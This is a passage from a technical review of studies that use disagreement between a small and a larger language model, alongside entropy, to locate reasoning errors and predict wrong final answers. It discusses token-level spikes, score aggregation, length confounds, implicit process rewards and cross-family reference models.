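| OlympiadBench | 1.92% | 14.19% | 14.53% |
| AIME 2024 | 1.96% | 15.41% | 13.28% |
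| AIME 2025 | 1.72% | 29.18% | 34.95% |
| All six | 1.89% | 14.13% | 15.75% |

Planning words are about 7.5 times as common at disagreement spikes as in the solutions overall. They are 8.3 times as common at entropy spikes, so using a second model does not strengthen this pattern. Planning words make up a larger share of disagreement spikes than of entropy spikes on only two of the six benchmarks, and the difference on MATH-500 is tiny.

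The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a 17-fold increase. That figure is based instead on the tokens the reference model wrote when the researchers let it replace some of the small model's choices. These tokens include words the reference model introduced, such as "Wait", so the figure describes the corrections, not where disagreement was high in the small model's own text.

Planning words are still a minority at the spikes, where about 86% of the classified tokens are execution tokens (numbers, symbols and variables). The increase from 1.89% to 14.13% means that a planning word is roughly 8.5 times as likely as an execution token to fall on a spike. It does not show that planning words fall on spikes more often than other words, because the classifier excludes other words. Execution tokens may be easy to predict, since a formula often leaves little choice about the next symbol. In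 that case, almost any group of words would look overrepresented by comparison.

The classifier also ignores context. It counts the "so" in "so 4 + 2 = 6" as planning, although the sentence only reports a calculation. It would not count "integration" or "substitution", even where the word determines which method the solution uses. Shen and colleagues describe the classifier as a coarse proxy and acknowledge that it misses planning that has no explicit marker.

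For the other pair, Meng and colleagues found that high-divergence tokens included common function words, reasoning terms and some fragments of equations, while low-divergence tokens were mostly numerals and operators. This broadly agrees with the keyword results. But "the" was among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions largely because it is common, and divergence was low in the great majority of its occurrences. Divergence probably depends on the choice that a word settles at a given point, such as which quantity to calculate next, which a list of keywords cannot capture.

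### Many differences do not change the meaning

In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) tried to separate differences in wording from differences in substance on a large scale. They wanted to save computing time by having a small model write most of a solution and calling a large one only where the choice of token matters, so they needed to know which differences between the two models were harmless.

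They used two reasoning models from the DeepSeek family, with 32 and 1.5 billion parameters, and labelled 7.6 million tokens in four steps:

1. The large model wrote solutions to mathematics, programming and general question-answering problems, always choosing its most likely token.
2. The small model processed the same text, and the researchers recorded its most likely token at each position. At about 90% of positions it was the same token, and these needed no further work.
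3. At the other positions, they put the small model's token in place of the original one and let the large model continue to the end of the sentence.
4. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared this sentence with the original and judged whether the change affected the meaning, reasoning, logic or conclusion.

If it did, the researchers labelled the token divergent. Otherwise they labelled the difference neutral, as with "let's" and "let us". The judging model's instructions give "integration by parts" and "u-substitution" as an example of a divergent pair, because they are different methods.

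| Type of problem | Models choose different tokens | Difference changes the meaning | Share of differences that are neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% | 58% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% | 54% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% | 52% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% | 54% |

In every type of problem, more than half of the differences were neutral, so a monitor that treated each difference as a possible mistake would raise more false alarms than useful ones, even if every change of meaning were an error. Many changes of meaning are not errors, because integration by parts and substitution, for example, may both solve the problem, and the judging model marks a sentence as different even if it only shifts the focus or adds information. The 4.9% is better read as a rough upper limit on how often, in text that the large model wrote, the small model's preferred token would introduce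 a mistake within the same sentence.

These percentages do not translate directly into rates for disagreement spikes. Fu and colleagues compared only the most likely token from each model. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other reverses them, the models choose different tokens, but the KL divergence between them is less than 0.001. A threshold on cross-entropy or KL divergence would ignore many such near-ties, so the share of harmless differences among spikes could be lower than 54%. It could also be higher for a pair with very different writing styles, since the two DeepSeek models learned to write in a similar way. The small model's recorded predictions also never followed an error of its own.

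Another weakness of the labels is that they only reflect a token's effect up to the end of its sentence. The large model also writes the rest of that sentence, so it may repair a bad token before the judging model evaluates the result. A difference that looks neutral may also matter later. Meng and colleagues observed that swapping tokens a human reader would consider interchangeable can lead to different solutions. Still, the labels seem to capture much of what matters. When Fu and colleagues used them to decide which model should write each token, the combination solved 16 of the 17 AIME 2024 problems that the large model could solve alone within 8,000 tokens.

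The small model's entropy was on average 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as at all the others. Most of the other tokens are ones on which the models agree, where entropy is usually low, so this ratio does not show whether entropy can separate a change of method from a change of wording. Testing that would require comparing divergent tokens with neutral ones.

Fu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the divergent label from the small model's outputs, and used it to decide when to call the large model on AIME problems. The network called the large model more often at the beginning and end of each thought, a stretch of reasoning between words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". So the choice of direction can matter at many points in a long solution, not only near the start. The network also called the large model less often in the final write-up than in the reasoning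 before it.

### A wrong answer can look unsurprising

An example in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how the reference model's dependence on the preceding text affects the scores. The post describes a training method in which a large model grades every token that a small one writes. The grade comes from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token, $\log p(y) - \log q(y)$, which is a single-sample estimate of the KL divergence.

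One example is a question about ice cubes in a frying pan from SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. The right answer is zero because the ice melts. Qwen3-4B treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The scores compare its token probabilities with those of the much larger Qwen3-235B, which solves the problem correctly. They were highest on the first tokens of the phrases that led the solution astray. The final answer received no penalty, although it was wrong.

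Disagreement can be low at a wrong answer because the answer follows from the text before it. Suppose a solution mistakenly adds up the ice cubes and has reached "5 + 6 =". Both models will give "11" a probability close to 1, so the difference between their log-probabilities will be close to zero. The large model would have avoided the sum if it had started from the question, but the score at this position measures only how well "11" continues the sum.

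Disagreement can therefore be high where a solution makes an error and low at every later step that depends on it. Scores can stay low after a spike even if the solution has not recovered, because the later steps may follow consistently from a false premise. An early error can make much of the remaining text predictable, which is another possible reason for the early peak that Shen and colleagues found.

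The pattern may be less clear with a reference model that often checks its own work. After an error, such a model may give a high probability to "Wait" or "But" at the start of the next sentence or a later one. If the answering model continues without checking, the score can rise there. The spike would then indicate that the reference model favours a correction, but not which earlier token needs correcting.

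Thinking Machines chose the ice-cube solution as an illustration, so it cannot show how often wrong turns produce high scores. It does show that a wrong final answer doesn't always produce a high score, even when the reference model can solve the problem. Averaging the score over a long answer may also dilute the scores of the few tokens that matter, because many other tokens merely follow from them.

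### Entropy where a solution first fails

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) located the mistakes in AMC and AIME solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same small model that Fu and colleagues used. The study used the model's own text and entropy, without a reference model.

Zhu and colleagues split each solution into segments at blank lines and asked Gemini 3 Pro whether each segment was valid, with people checking the judgements. A segment was invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the solution from reaching the right answer. They call the change from a valid segment to an invalid one a failure onset. More than 85% of onsets came in the first 30% of the solution, and 43.5% of failed solutions had exactly one invalid segment.

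Average segment entropy was much higher at the onset than in the surrounding segments. Invalid segments also had higher entropy than valid ones overall. This is more direct evidence than the overlap between two scores, because the labels come from the content of the solution. It supports the idea that uncertainty and mistakes often occur together, at least in this model.

As with disagreement, errors may look early partly because failed solutions are long. Zhu and colleagues found that failed solutions were much longer than successful ones, and that most of the extra length came after the onset. An error in the 12th segment is 60% of the way through a solution with 20 segments but only 24% of the way through one with 50, so it looks earlier in the longer solution even though it began after the same amount of work.

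The later segments were usually coherent and consistent with the original error. Gemini labeled each segment based on the problem and the segments before it, so it could label a correct deduction from a false premise as valid. The labels therefore depend on the preceding text, much like the scores in the ice-cube example. This may be why so many failed solutions had only one invalid segment.

Entropy can rise on average at the onset of a failure and still be an unreliable way to find it. Suppose a solution has 50 segments and one onset, and a monitor flags the five segments with the highest entropy. Even if the onset is always among them, four of the five flags are false alarms. Some of those would fall where the model is choosing between several good methods. The average also doesn't show how many failures begin at low entropy.

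A flagged choice also does not always determine whether the solution succeeds. Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid segment before each onset and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. In those cases, the small model could solve the problem from that point and had failed because of the particular continuation it first sampled. In the remaining cases, the model may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or the trouble may have begun before the segment that Gemini marked as invalid.

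Zhu and colleagues' labelled solutions would also allow a direct test of disagreement, since Fu and colleagues have already paired this small model with the 32-billion-parameter one. Computing the KL divergence between the two models on these solutions would show whether it rises at the onsets where entropy stays low, and how often it rises where nothing has gone wrong.

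## Predicting a wrong final answer from accumulated disagreement

A 500-token solution has 500 disagreement scores. To predict whether its final answer is wrong, researchers have to combine them into one failure score, and different ways of combining them can rank the same solutions in opposite orders.

### Four ways to combine token scores

The simplest failure score is the sum of the disagreement over all tokens. It counts every disagreement, however small, and grows with each token, so a long solution nearly always scores higher than a short one. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean, which removes the direct effect of length, but a few bad steps in a long solution barely change it. Gorbett and Jana use cross-model perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean surprisal.

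The maximum keeps only the highest token score. It suits a solution that fails at a single step, but one unusual word can decide the result. It also tends to rise with length, because a longer text has more chances to contain an extreme value. The mean of the top K scores is a compromise between the maximum (K = 1) and the ordinary mean (K equal to the number of tokens).

The table compares the four scores on invented solutions in which a spike scores 4 and every other token scores 0.05.

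| Solution | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Mean of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 5 spikes | 24.8 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 tokens, 5 spikes | 69.8 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 tokens, 50 spikes | 247.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.03 |
| 4,000 tokens, 200 spikes | 990.0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.00 |

The ordinary mean depends on the rate of spikes, which is 5% in every row except the second. The top-100 mean depends on the number of spikes, so it is the same for the first two solutions, which both have five. It is about eight times higher with fifty spikes and stops rising once there are a hundred.

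### The top-100 test

Shen and colleagues predicted failures of Qwen3-0.6B-Base from the mean of the 100 highest scores, with Qwen3-8B as the reference model. They calculated this mean once from cross-entropy disagreement and once from the small model's own entropy.

| Benchmark | Token score | AUROC | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Entropy | 0.718 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | Disagreement | 0.773 | 0.71 |
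| GSM8K | Entropy | 0.817 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Disagreement | 0.851 | 0.84 |

Disagreement predicted wrong answers better than entropy did on both benchmarks. If one wrong and one right solution are drawn at random from MATH-500, entropy is higher for the right one 28% of the time, and disagreement is higher for it 23% of the time. On GSM8K the figures are 18% and 15%. Using the second model removes about a fifth of these ordering errors on each benchmark, and the small model's entropy alone provides most of the predictive power.

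The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they depend on how many solutions are wrong and on the cut-off above which a solution counts as a predicted failure, which the paper does not state. Across the paper's main experiments, the small model got 27.6% of its MATH-500 attempts right, so predicting that every solution was wrong would be correct about 72% of the time, slightly more often than the disagreement score. On GSM8K, the same rule would be correct about 70% of the time, well below the disagreement score's 84%. These comparisons hold only if the solutions in the prediction test had a similar mix of right and wrong answers.

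Shen and colleagues give no confidence intervals or sample size for this test. They may have used 100 solutions per benchmark, since all four accuracies are whole percentages and another analysis in the paper uses 100 problems from each. With 100 solutions, 28 of them right, the standard error of the MATH-500 AUROC would be about 0.05, nearly as large as the advantage over entropy. The error of the difference would be smaller because both scores come from the same solutions, but the advantage could still be partly due to chance. For this test, the paper reports results for only one value of K and one model pair, on two of the six benchmarks, with no control for length. Gorbett and Jana tested their own scores on many more model pairs.

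Shen and colleagues conclude that the rare, early spikes they describe elsewhere in the paper also predict failure. But they define spikes as the top 1% of tokens, which is four tokens in a 400-token solution, while the failure score uses the top 100, a quarter of the solution. On short solutions, the score therefore includes many tokens that don't count as spikes. Repeating the test with K = 5 or K = 20 would show how much the highest-scoring tokens contribute.

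Problem difficulty is another possible explanation. Hard problems lead to more wrong answers, and the two models may also disagree more on them from the first line. A score that measured only difficulty could reach a high AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong attempts at the same problem. It would still help someone decide which questions to send to a larger model, but it wouldn't help them choose among several answers to one question.

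Disagreement adds little when the second model is a near-copy of the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) measured disagreement between copies of a single small model stored at different numerical precisions. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, entropy alone detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.767. A classifier that combined the model's confidence with the disagreement between copies raised this by only 0.003 (interval −0.001 to 0.006). The copies share almost everything they have learned, including their mistakes, so the larger gains with Qwen3-8B probably come from what that model learned differently.

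### Longer solutions get higher scores

The top-100 mean can rise with answer length even when the two models disagree at the same rate. If 5% of tokens score 4 and the rest score 0.05, a 100-token answer gets 0.25 and a 1,000-token answer gets 2.03. A detector with a threshold of 1 would accept the shorter answer and flag the longer one.

This matters because right and wrong solutions usually differ in length. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, found that the median wrong solution was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, with results pooled over three models. The lengths still overlapped a lot, so length alone could not show whether a particular solution was right.

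Output length alone can be a strong predictor of correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length across eight models on MATH-500, all above the 0.773 that Shen and colleagues report for disagreement on the same benchmark. The models are different, so the comparison doesn't show that length would beat disagreement for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, but it makes length the obvious baseline to report. Length transferred badly between benchmarks. When the researchers fitted the signal on one benchmark and applied it to another, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, depending on the model. A disagreement score that gets much of its predictive power from length may transfer badly too.

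The small model's repetition loops complicate this. In the soccer example from Shen and colleagues, the model makes several attempts before looping. Each new attempt adds places where the reference model might disagree, so it can raise the top-100 mean.

A loop's effect on the scores depends on how the reference model reacts to it. If the reference model comes to predict the repeated passage, the scores on the repeated tokens fall to almost zero. Suppose a 400-token attempt has 20 spikes and then loops until the 16,384-token limit. Its top-100 mean stays at 0.84, but its ordinary mean falls from 0.25 to 0.006, low enough to rank this failure among the safest solutions in the set. If the reference model instead keeps predicting that the text will end after each repeated answer, every repetition adds a spike. A 100-token passage would repeat about 160 times, enough to fill the top 100 with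 the same disagreement about when to stop. The top-100 mean would then correctly predict failure, but a simple check for repeated text could do the same without a second model.

The comparison with entropy is less vulnerable to this problem than the absolute figures, because Shen and colleagues combined both token scores in the same way. Length could raise both AUROCs and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. But it could also affect them unequally, because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few extra spikes can move its average more than entropy's.

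Some sensitivity to length may even be appropriate. If each spike carried an independent 2% risk of a fatal error, a solution with five spikes would fail about 10% of the time and one with fifty about 64% of the time. A score that counts spikes would then be better than one that measures their rate. Whether disagreement adds anything to length is a separate question, and the eight attempts that Shen and colleagues drew for each problem could answer it:

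1. Cut each solution off where it begins to repeat itself.
2. For each problem, pair right attempts with wrong ones of nearly the same length, say within 10%.
3. Count how often the wrong attempt in a pair has the higher disagreement score, and do the same for entropy.

Length alone should get close to 50% of these pairs right, as should any score that measures only problem difficulty. A clearly higher figure for disagreement would show that it reflects something in the solution other than length or difficulty. On MATH-500, the small model solved 67% of problems at least once in eight attempts, although only 27.6% of all attempts were right, so there should be enough suitable problems. The test would leave out failures that run much longer than any right attempt, so it would understate how well a detector works in ordinary use.

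Matching solutions by length also does not show how length alone affects a score. *U-Space* tested this for uncertainty scores by adding text to the reasoning that should not have changed the model's certainty, while keeping the question and answer fixed. Some scores rose and others fell, which the paper attributes to their different rules for combining token values. The same experiment would work for disagreement, comparing the four scores in the first table.

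### Predicting failure before the solution ends

Shen and colleagues calculated their score from finished solutions, so their result doesn't show that the score can predict a wrong answer before the solution is finished. A monitor could track the mean of the 100 highest token scores so far, but this mean can't fall once the text has more than 100 tokens. It would often cross a threshold chosen for finished solutions too late to give an early warning, and a lower threshold would eventually flag many long solutions that are going well.

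Studies of a single model's own signals have tested predictions made earlier in a solution. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) calculated five measures of uncertainty at each token, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They trained a simple classifier to predict a wrong answer from the mean and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They compared each early window with the full solution on 23 combinations of model and task.

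The table below gives performance as PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the classifier flags. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate, which varies by row, so values are not comparable across rows.

| Model and benchmark | First 128 tokens | First 256 | First 512 | Full solution |
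|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.420 | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.337 | 0.462 | 0.507 | 0.484 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.427 | 0.465 | 0.442 | 0.517 |

Thoria and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and later tokens mostly add noise, so disagreement over an early window predicts a wrong answer better than disagreement over the full solution. In persistent uncertainty, evidence of trouble keeps accumulating, so the full solution predicts best. They classify 14 of the 23 combinations as committed failure and nine as persistent uncertainty.

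The evidence for two separate kinds is weaker than those counts suggest. The paper counts the early window doing better than the full solution in all 14 committed cases as a successful prediction, but it classified cases as committed only if their best early window did better. Choosing the best of several windows also favours the early ones. Even so, their pooled advantage over the full solution was only 0.013, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.020.

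In many of these combinations, the first few hundred tokens predicted failure about as well as the entire solution did. That would be enough for a monitor to stop bad attempts early, although the result for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K shows that 128 tokens can be too few.

Thoria and colleagues also partly accounted for length by removing everything after the final answer. This made a large difference when they used uncertainty to decide which questions needed a majority vote over 15 solutions. With Gemma4-31B on GPQA Diamond, they skipped the vote for the 20% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, measured on a single solution. With the text after the answer removed, the remaining questions included all of those on which the majority answer was wrong, compared with only 65% when it was left in.

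Even with that text removed, the reasoning before the answer may still be longer in failed solutions. Calculating disagreement over a fixed window, such as the first 400 tokens, would reduce this problem further, because every solution that reaches the end of the window contributes the same number of tokens. It would also test whether disagreement can warn of a wrong answer early, since the reference model can score a partial solution as easily as a complete one.

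Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, studied how uncertainty changes over the course of a solution. They used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. For each kind of uncertainty, they recorded separate averages for the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the solution, along with the slope of a fitted line and how well it fit. They dropped solutions without a final answer, which should exclude many runaway loops.

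On GSM8K, a simple classifier trained on these features reached AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.807. The highest was for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where features of next-token entropy alone gave 0.788. With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC was 0.801, but a GSM8K solution can be nearly finished by then, so this is limited evidence that the classifier can give early warning. Results varied much more on ProntoQA, where Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.799 but Qwen2.5-0.5B reached only 0.519, close to chance.

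One of their examples also shows a weakness of basing a failure score on the single highest token. In a probability question, Qwen3-0.6B misread "how much more likely" as asking for a ratio instead of a difference. Uncertainty there rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens, but the largest peaks were at the solution's opening and its "Final Answer" heading, so the score would have come from one of those peaks instead of the mistake.

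### Wrong answers that look familiar to the model

Grünefeld and colleagues also estimated epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of knowledge. Reasoning tokens had more of it when the model got the question wrong, as expected on the simplest theory. But wrong final answers had less of it than right ones, contrary to that theory.

They interpret this to mean that a failing model takes steps that its training data supports poorly but reaches an answer that the data supports well. It might, for instance, make an awkward argument for a number that often appears as the answer to similar questions. The classifier relied mostly on the uncertainty of the reasoning, so the reversed result for answers contributed little to the AUROCs.

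Their measure is quite different from disagreement between two models. It estimates how much the probability of a token $y$ would vary if the model's parameters $\theta$ were slightly different:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p(y)] \approx \lVert \nabla_\theta\, p(y) \rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, which describes how strongly the probability responds to small changes in each parameter. For the final answer, the researchers calculated how sensitive that answer's probability was at every step of the reasoning. The calculation doesn't use a second model. A low value means that the prediction is stable under small changes to this model, but the prediction can still be wrong.

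Disagreement with a reference model could therefore be high on these answers. The KL divergence serves as epistemic uncertainty in the formula for total uncertainty, but it compares the model with another that has different parameters and often different training. If the reference model has not learned the same misleading pattern, its probabilities will differ from the first model's, however stable those are. If both models learned the pattern from similar data, neither measure will help. The finding of Grünefeld and colleagues is a reason to use a second model, but it doesn't show that one would catch the errors. Showing that would require calculating both measures on the same wrong answers.

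### Training two models so that their difference predicts correctness

The reference models discussed so far were not trained to predict failure. An older line of research uses nearly the same arithmetic but trains one of the two models to do so. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Training one normally requires a label for every step, but they used only labels marking whole solutions as right or wrong.

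They started with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept one fixed and trained the other. If $m$ is the trained copy and $m_0$ the fixed one, the score of a solution $y$ with $T$ tokens is

$$r(y) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \frac{m(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{m_0(y_i \mid y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$ and $\beta$ is a constant, which they set to 0.05. In one version of the method, a function converts the score into a probability that the solution is right, and training adjusts $m$ until right solutions get high probabilities and wrong ones low. Tokens that are more common in right solutions tend to become more likely under $m$ than under $m_0$.

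The same sum over the first $t$ tokens gives a score $r_t$ for a partial solution. Yuan and colleagues proved that it is a kind of average over the ways in which the solution might continue:

$$r_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The average is over continuations written by $m_0$ and gives extra weight to those with high scores. The proof uses the fact that the exponential inside the average is the ratio of the probabilities that $m$ and $m_0$ give to the complete solution. Averaging over all possible continuations cancels the probabilities $m_0$ gives them, and the probabilities $m$ gives them add up to 1, which leaves the ratio for the first $t$ tokens.

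This proof does not involve correctness, and the identity holds for any two language models with the same vocabulary, including a small model and an off-the-shelf reference model. If $m$ is the reference model and $m_0$ the answering model, the sum is a single-sample estimate of the negative of their accumulated KL divergence. The sum tracks correctness in the method of Yuan and colleagues because they trained for this. For a pair not trained this way, only experiments can show whether it does.

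Yuan and colleagues tested their method by having three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, write up to 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and using the scores to select one. They judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step, which corresponds to taking the maximum disagreement across steps. A solution chosen at random would be right 39.1% of the time on average over the three models. The best version of the method raised this to 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which creates step labels by sampling many continuations. Another version reached 48.4% with about 1/39 of Math-Shepherd's computation for data collection and training.

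They also tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone as the scorer, without training it on their correctness labels, and it reached 45.8%. More than half of the improvement over random choice therefore came from one model's ordinary token probabilities. Dropping the fixed copy after training changed the results little. In this experiment, training seems to have mattered more than comparing two models.

Later work found that a score can rank whole solutions well and still be poor at locating mistakes. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, explain that training fixes only the total for a solution. For example, step scores of −2, 0 and 0 have the same total as scores of 1, 1 and −4, but they place the mistake in the first step instead of the last. Training on final answers does little to favour either pattern. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM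 Interaction* (2026) also describes the scores of individual tokens as noisy and often poor at generalising to new data. The scores are sensitive to formatting too. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which used the method as a baseline, inserted no extra markers between steps because they would have changed the token probabilities.

Gao and colleagues modified the original method by dividing the running sum by the number of tokens, because its size generally grows with length, and by training the score at every point in the solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. On ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors in mathematics solutions, these changes raised the F1 score, for which 100 is perfect, from 25.4 to 39.1 with Qwen3-0.6B-Base and from 42.2 to 45.6 with Qwen3-8B-Base. The improvement in choosing among complete solutions was much smaller, from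 25.1% to 28.1% correct with the 0.6B model and from 46.7% to 46.8% with the 8B model.

They also varied which part of the solution counted most in training. With Qwen3-0.6B-Base, giving more weight to later tokens was best for choosing among MATH-500 solutions, with 46.5% correct compared with 43.1% when earlier tokens had more weight. Giving more weight to earlier tokens was better for locating errors, with an F1 score of 40.1 compared with 37.2 for later tokens. The best way to combine disagreement scores may likewise depend on whether the aim is to reject a finished answer or to find the step where it went wrong.

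## Tests with reference models from other families

Shen and colleagues used one pair of Qwen3 models to test whether accumulated disagreement predicts wrong answers. Gorbett and Jana tested up to 15 pairs on each of four tasks. They used seven instruction-tuned models from five families: Gemma-270M, Qwen-0.5B and Qwen-7B, Llama-1B and Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, and OLMo-7B. In every pair, the reference model was at least as accurate on the task as the answering model.

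The answering model generated one answer by greedy decoding for each of up to 2,000 questions per task, and the reference model processed the question and answer in a single forward pass. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and its answers are single letters. TriviaQA contains questions about short facts, with or without an accompanying passage, and the answers were at most 8 tokens long. GSM8K was the only task in which the models wrote out several steps of reasoning, and its solutions could be up to 256 tokens long.

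That reading gives both CMP, which reflects the reference model's surprisal at the written tokens, and CME, the reference model's average entropy. Both scores are averages, so one bad token counts for much less in a long answer than in a short one. If the reference model gives a one-letter answer a probability of 0.01, CMP is 100, whereas a probability of 0.9 would make it 1.11. In a 100-token solution where the other 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the same bad token raises CMP only from 1.11 to 1.16. Ordinary variation in wording could easily hide that change.

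### Large gains on MMLU and small ones on GSM8K

The table shows the mean AUROC over all pairs.

| Task | Answering model's entropy | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

CMP did better than entropy on 12 of the 15 MMLU pairs. For a one-letter answer, CMP is 1 divided by the probability that the reference model gives that letter. The reference model has read only the question at that point, so CMP measures how unlikely it was to choose the same answer. When OLMo-7B was wrong and Llama-8B was right, CMP averaged about nine times its mean over the other cases, while OLMo-7B's entropy was about the same in all cases.

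On TriviaQA, the second model adds little on average. CME is slightly ahead of entropy with the passage, and entropy is ahead of both scores without it. The results with the passage need some caution. Llama-8B answered 67% of the questions correctly without the passage but only 43% with it, so some of its wrong answers may be badly formatted or cut off at 8 tokens. The scores may be detecting these problems rather than factual mistakes.

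The gain on GSM8K is small. A CMP AUROC of 0.623 means a randomly chosen correct solution has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 38% of the time. CMP did better than entropy on 13 of the 15 pairs, but four of those involve Gemma-270M, which solved only 5% of the problems and whose entropy did worse than chance. Without Gemma, the means are 0.663 for CMP and 0.632 for entropy.

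The pair most like the one Shen and colleagues used is Qwen-0.5B with Qwen-7B as the second model. On GSM8K, this pair had an AUROC of 0.664 for CMP and 0.640 for entropy, compared with 0.851 for disagreement and 0.817 for entropy in the top-100 test. The second model adds a similar amount in both studies, 0.02 to 0.03, but both scores are much lower in Gorbett and Jana's. They averaged over all tokens and stopped solutions at 256 tokens, so length and endless repetition had much less chance to raise the scores. This fits the suspicion that length accounts for part of the high AUROCs in the top-100 test, although the models and sampling settings also differ.

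### Scoring the reasoning or only the answer

Gorbett and Jana repeated the GSM8K test on eight pairs, calculating CMP once over the whole solution and once over only the digits of the final answer. Mean AUROC was 0.663 for the whole solution and 0.618 for the final answer, and CMP over the whole solution did better on six of the eight pairs. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the disagreement is concentrated mostly in the final answer.

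However, entropy, which needs no second model, reached 0.623 on the same eight pairs, so CMP did no better than entropy when it scored only the final answer. CMP's average advantage over entropy depends entirely on including the reasoning. Results varied widely between pairs. With Qwen-7B as the reference model, scoring only the final answer gave 0.854 for OLMo-7B and 0.456, which is below chance, for Qwen-0.5B.

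Accumulating disagreement over the reasoning therefore helps a little on average. Either several small disagreements or one very surprising step can raise the mean, so this result doesn't show that small disagreements add up to a failure. Comparing the mean with the maximum or a top-K mean on the same solutions would help separate the two explanations.

### Letting the reference model solve the problem

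A method that takes more computation has the reference model write its own solution and checks whether the two final answers match. Gorbett and Jana compared this method with their own scores and two other methods, on pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
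| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking the reference model whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Comparing final answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Comparing the two models' answers gives only two possible scores, match or mismatch. The AUROC of this comparison is the average of the share of wrong answers that differ from the reference model's answer and the share of right answers that match it. If 95% of the wrong answers differ and 85% of the right ones match, the AUROC is 0.90.

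On MMLU, CMP does almost as well as comparing answers, as expected, because both scores depend on which letter the reference model gives the highest probability. On GSM8K, CMP does much worse. For Llama-1B with Qwen-7B as the reference model, comparing answers reached 0.985 and CMP reached 0.652. Qwen-7B can solve 90% of these problems on its own, but CMP makes little use of that ability. As in the ice-cube example, the reference model can give a wrong answer a high probability when it follows the reasoning that led to it.

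Semantic entropy needs no reference model. The answering model writes several answers to the same question (ten in this test), and another program groups those that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of the groups, so it is zero if all ten answers agree and highest if all ten differ. Semantic entropy did much better than CMP on GSM8K, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats in every answer.

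Asking the reference model directly whether an answer was right worked poorly. This method averaged 0.603 on GSM8K and gave 0.463 in a separate test on eight of the same pairs, so the result seems sensitive to the set-up.

The argument for CMP and CME is that they take little compute. Gorbett and Jana estimate that having the reference model write its own answer of $T$ tokens takes between 1 and $T$ times as much compute as a single reading, and that semantic entropy takes at least ten times as much. A practical objection to comparing answers is that once a much stronger reference model has solved the problem, the user would usually do better to take its answer.

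Gorbett and Jana also tested the scores for routing, where the small model answers most questions and the larger one handles those with the highest scores. They measured the fraction of the accuracy gap between the two models that routing closes, averaged over every possible share of questions sent to the larger model. Choosing questions at random would give 0.5. On pairs with an accuracy gap of more than five points, CMP averaged 0.803 on MMLU and 0.628 on GSM8K, compared with 0.546 and 0.583 for entropy. CMP also did better on TriviaQA without the passage (0.681 compared with 0.626), even though entropy had the higher AUROC there. This may be because entropy is high on questions that neither model can answer, and sending those to the larger model gains nothing.

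### Comparing the meaning of several models' answers

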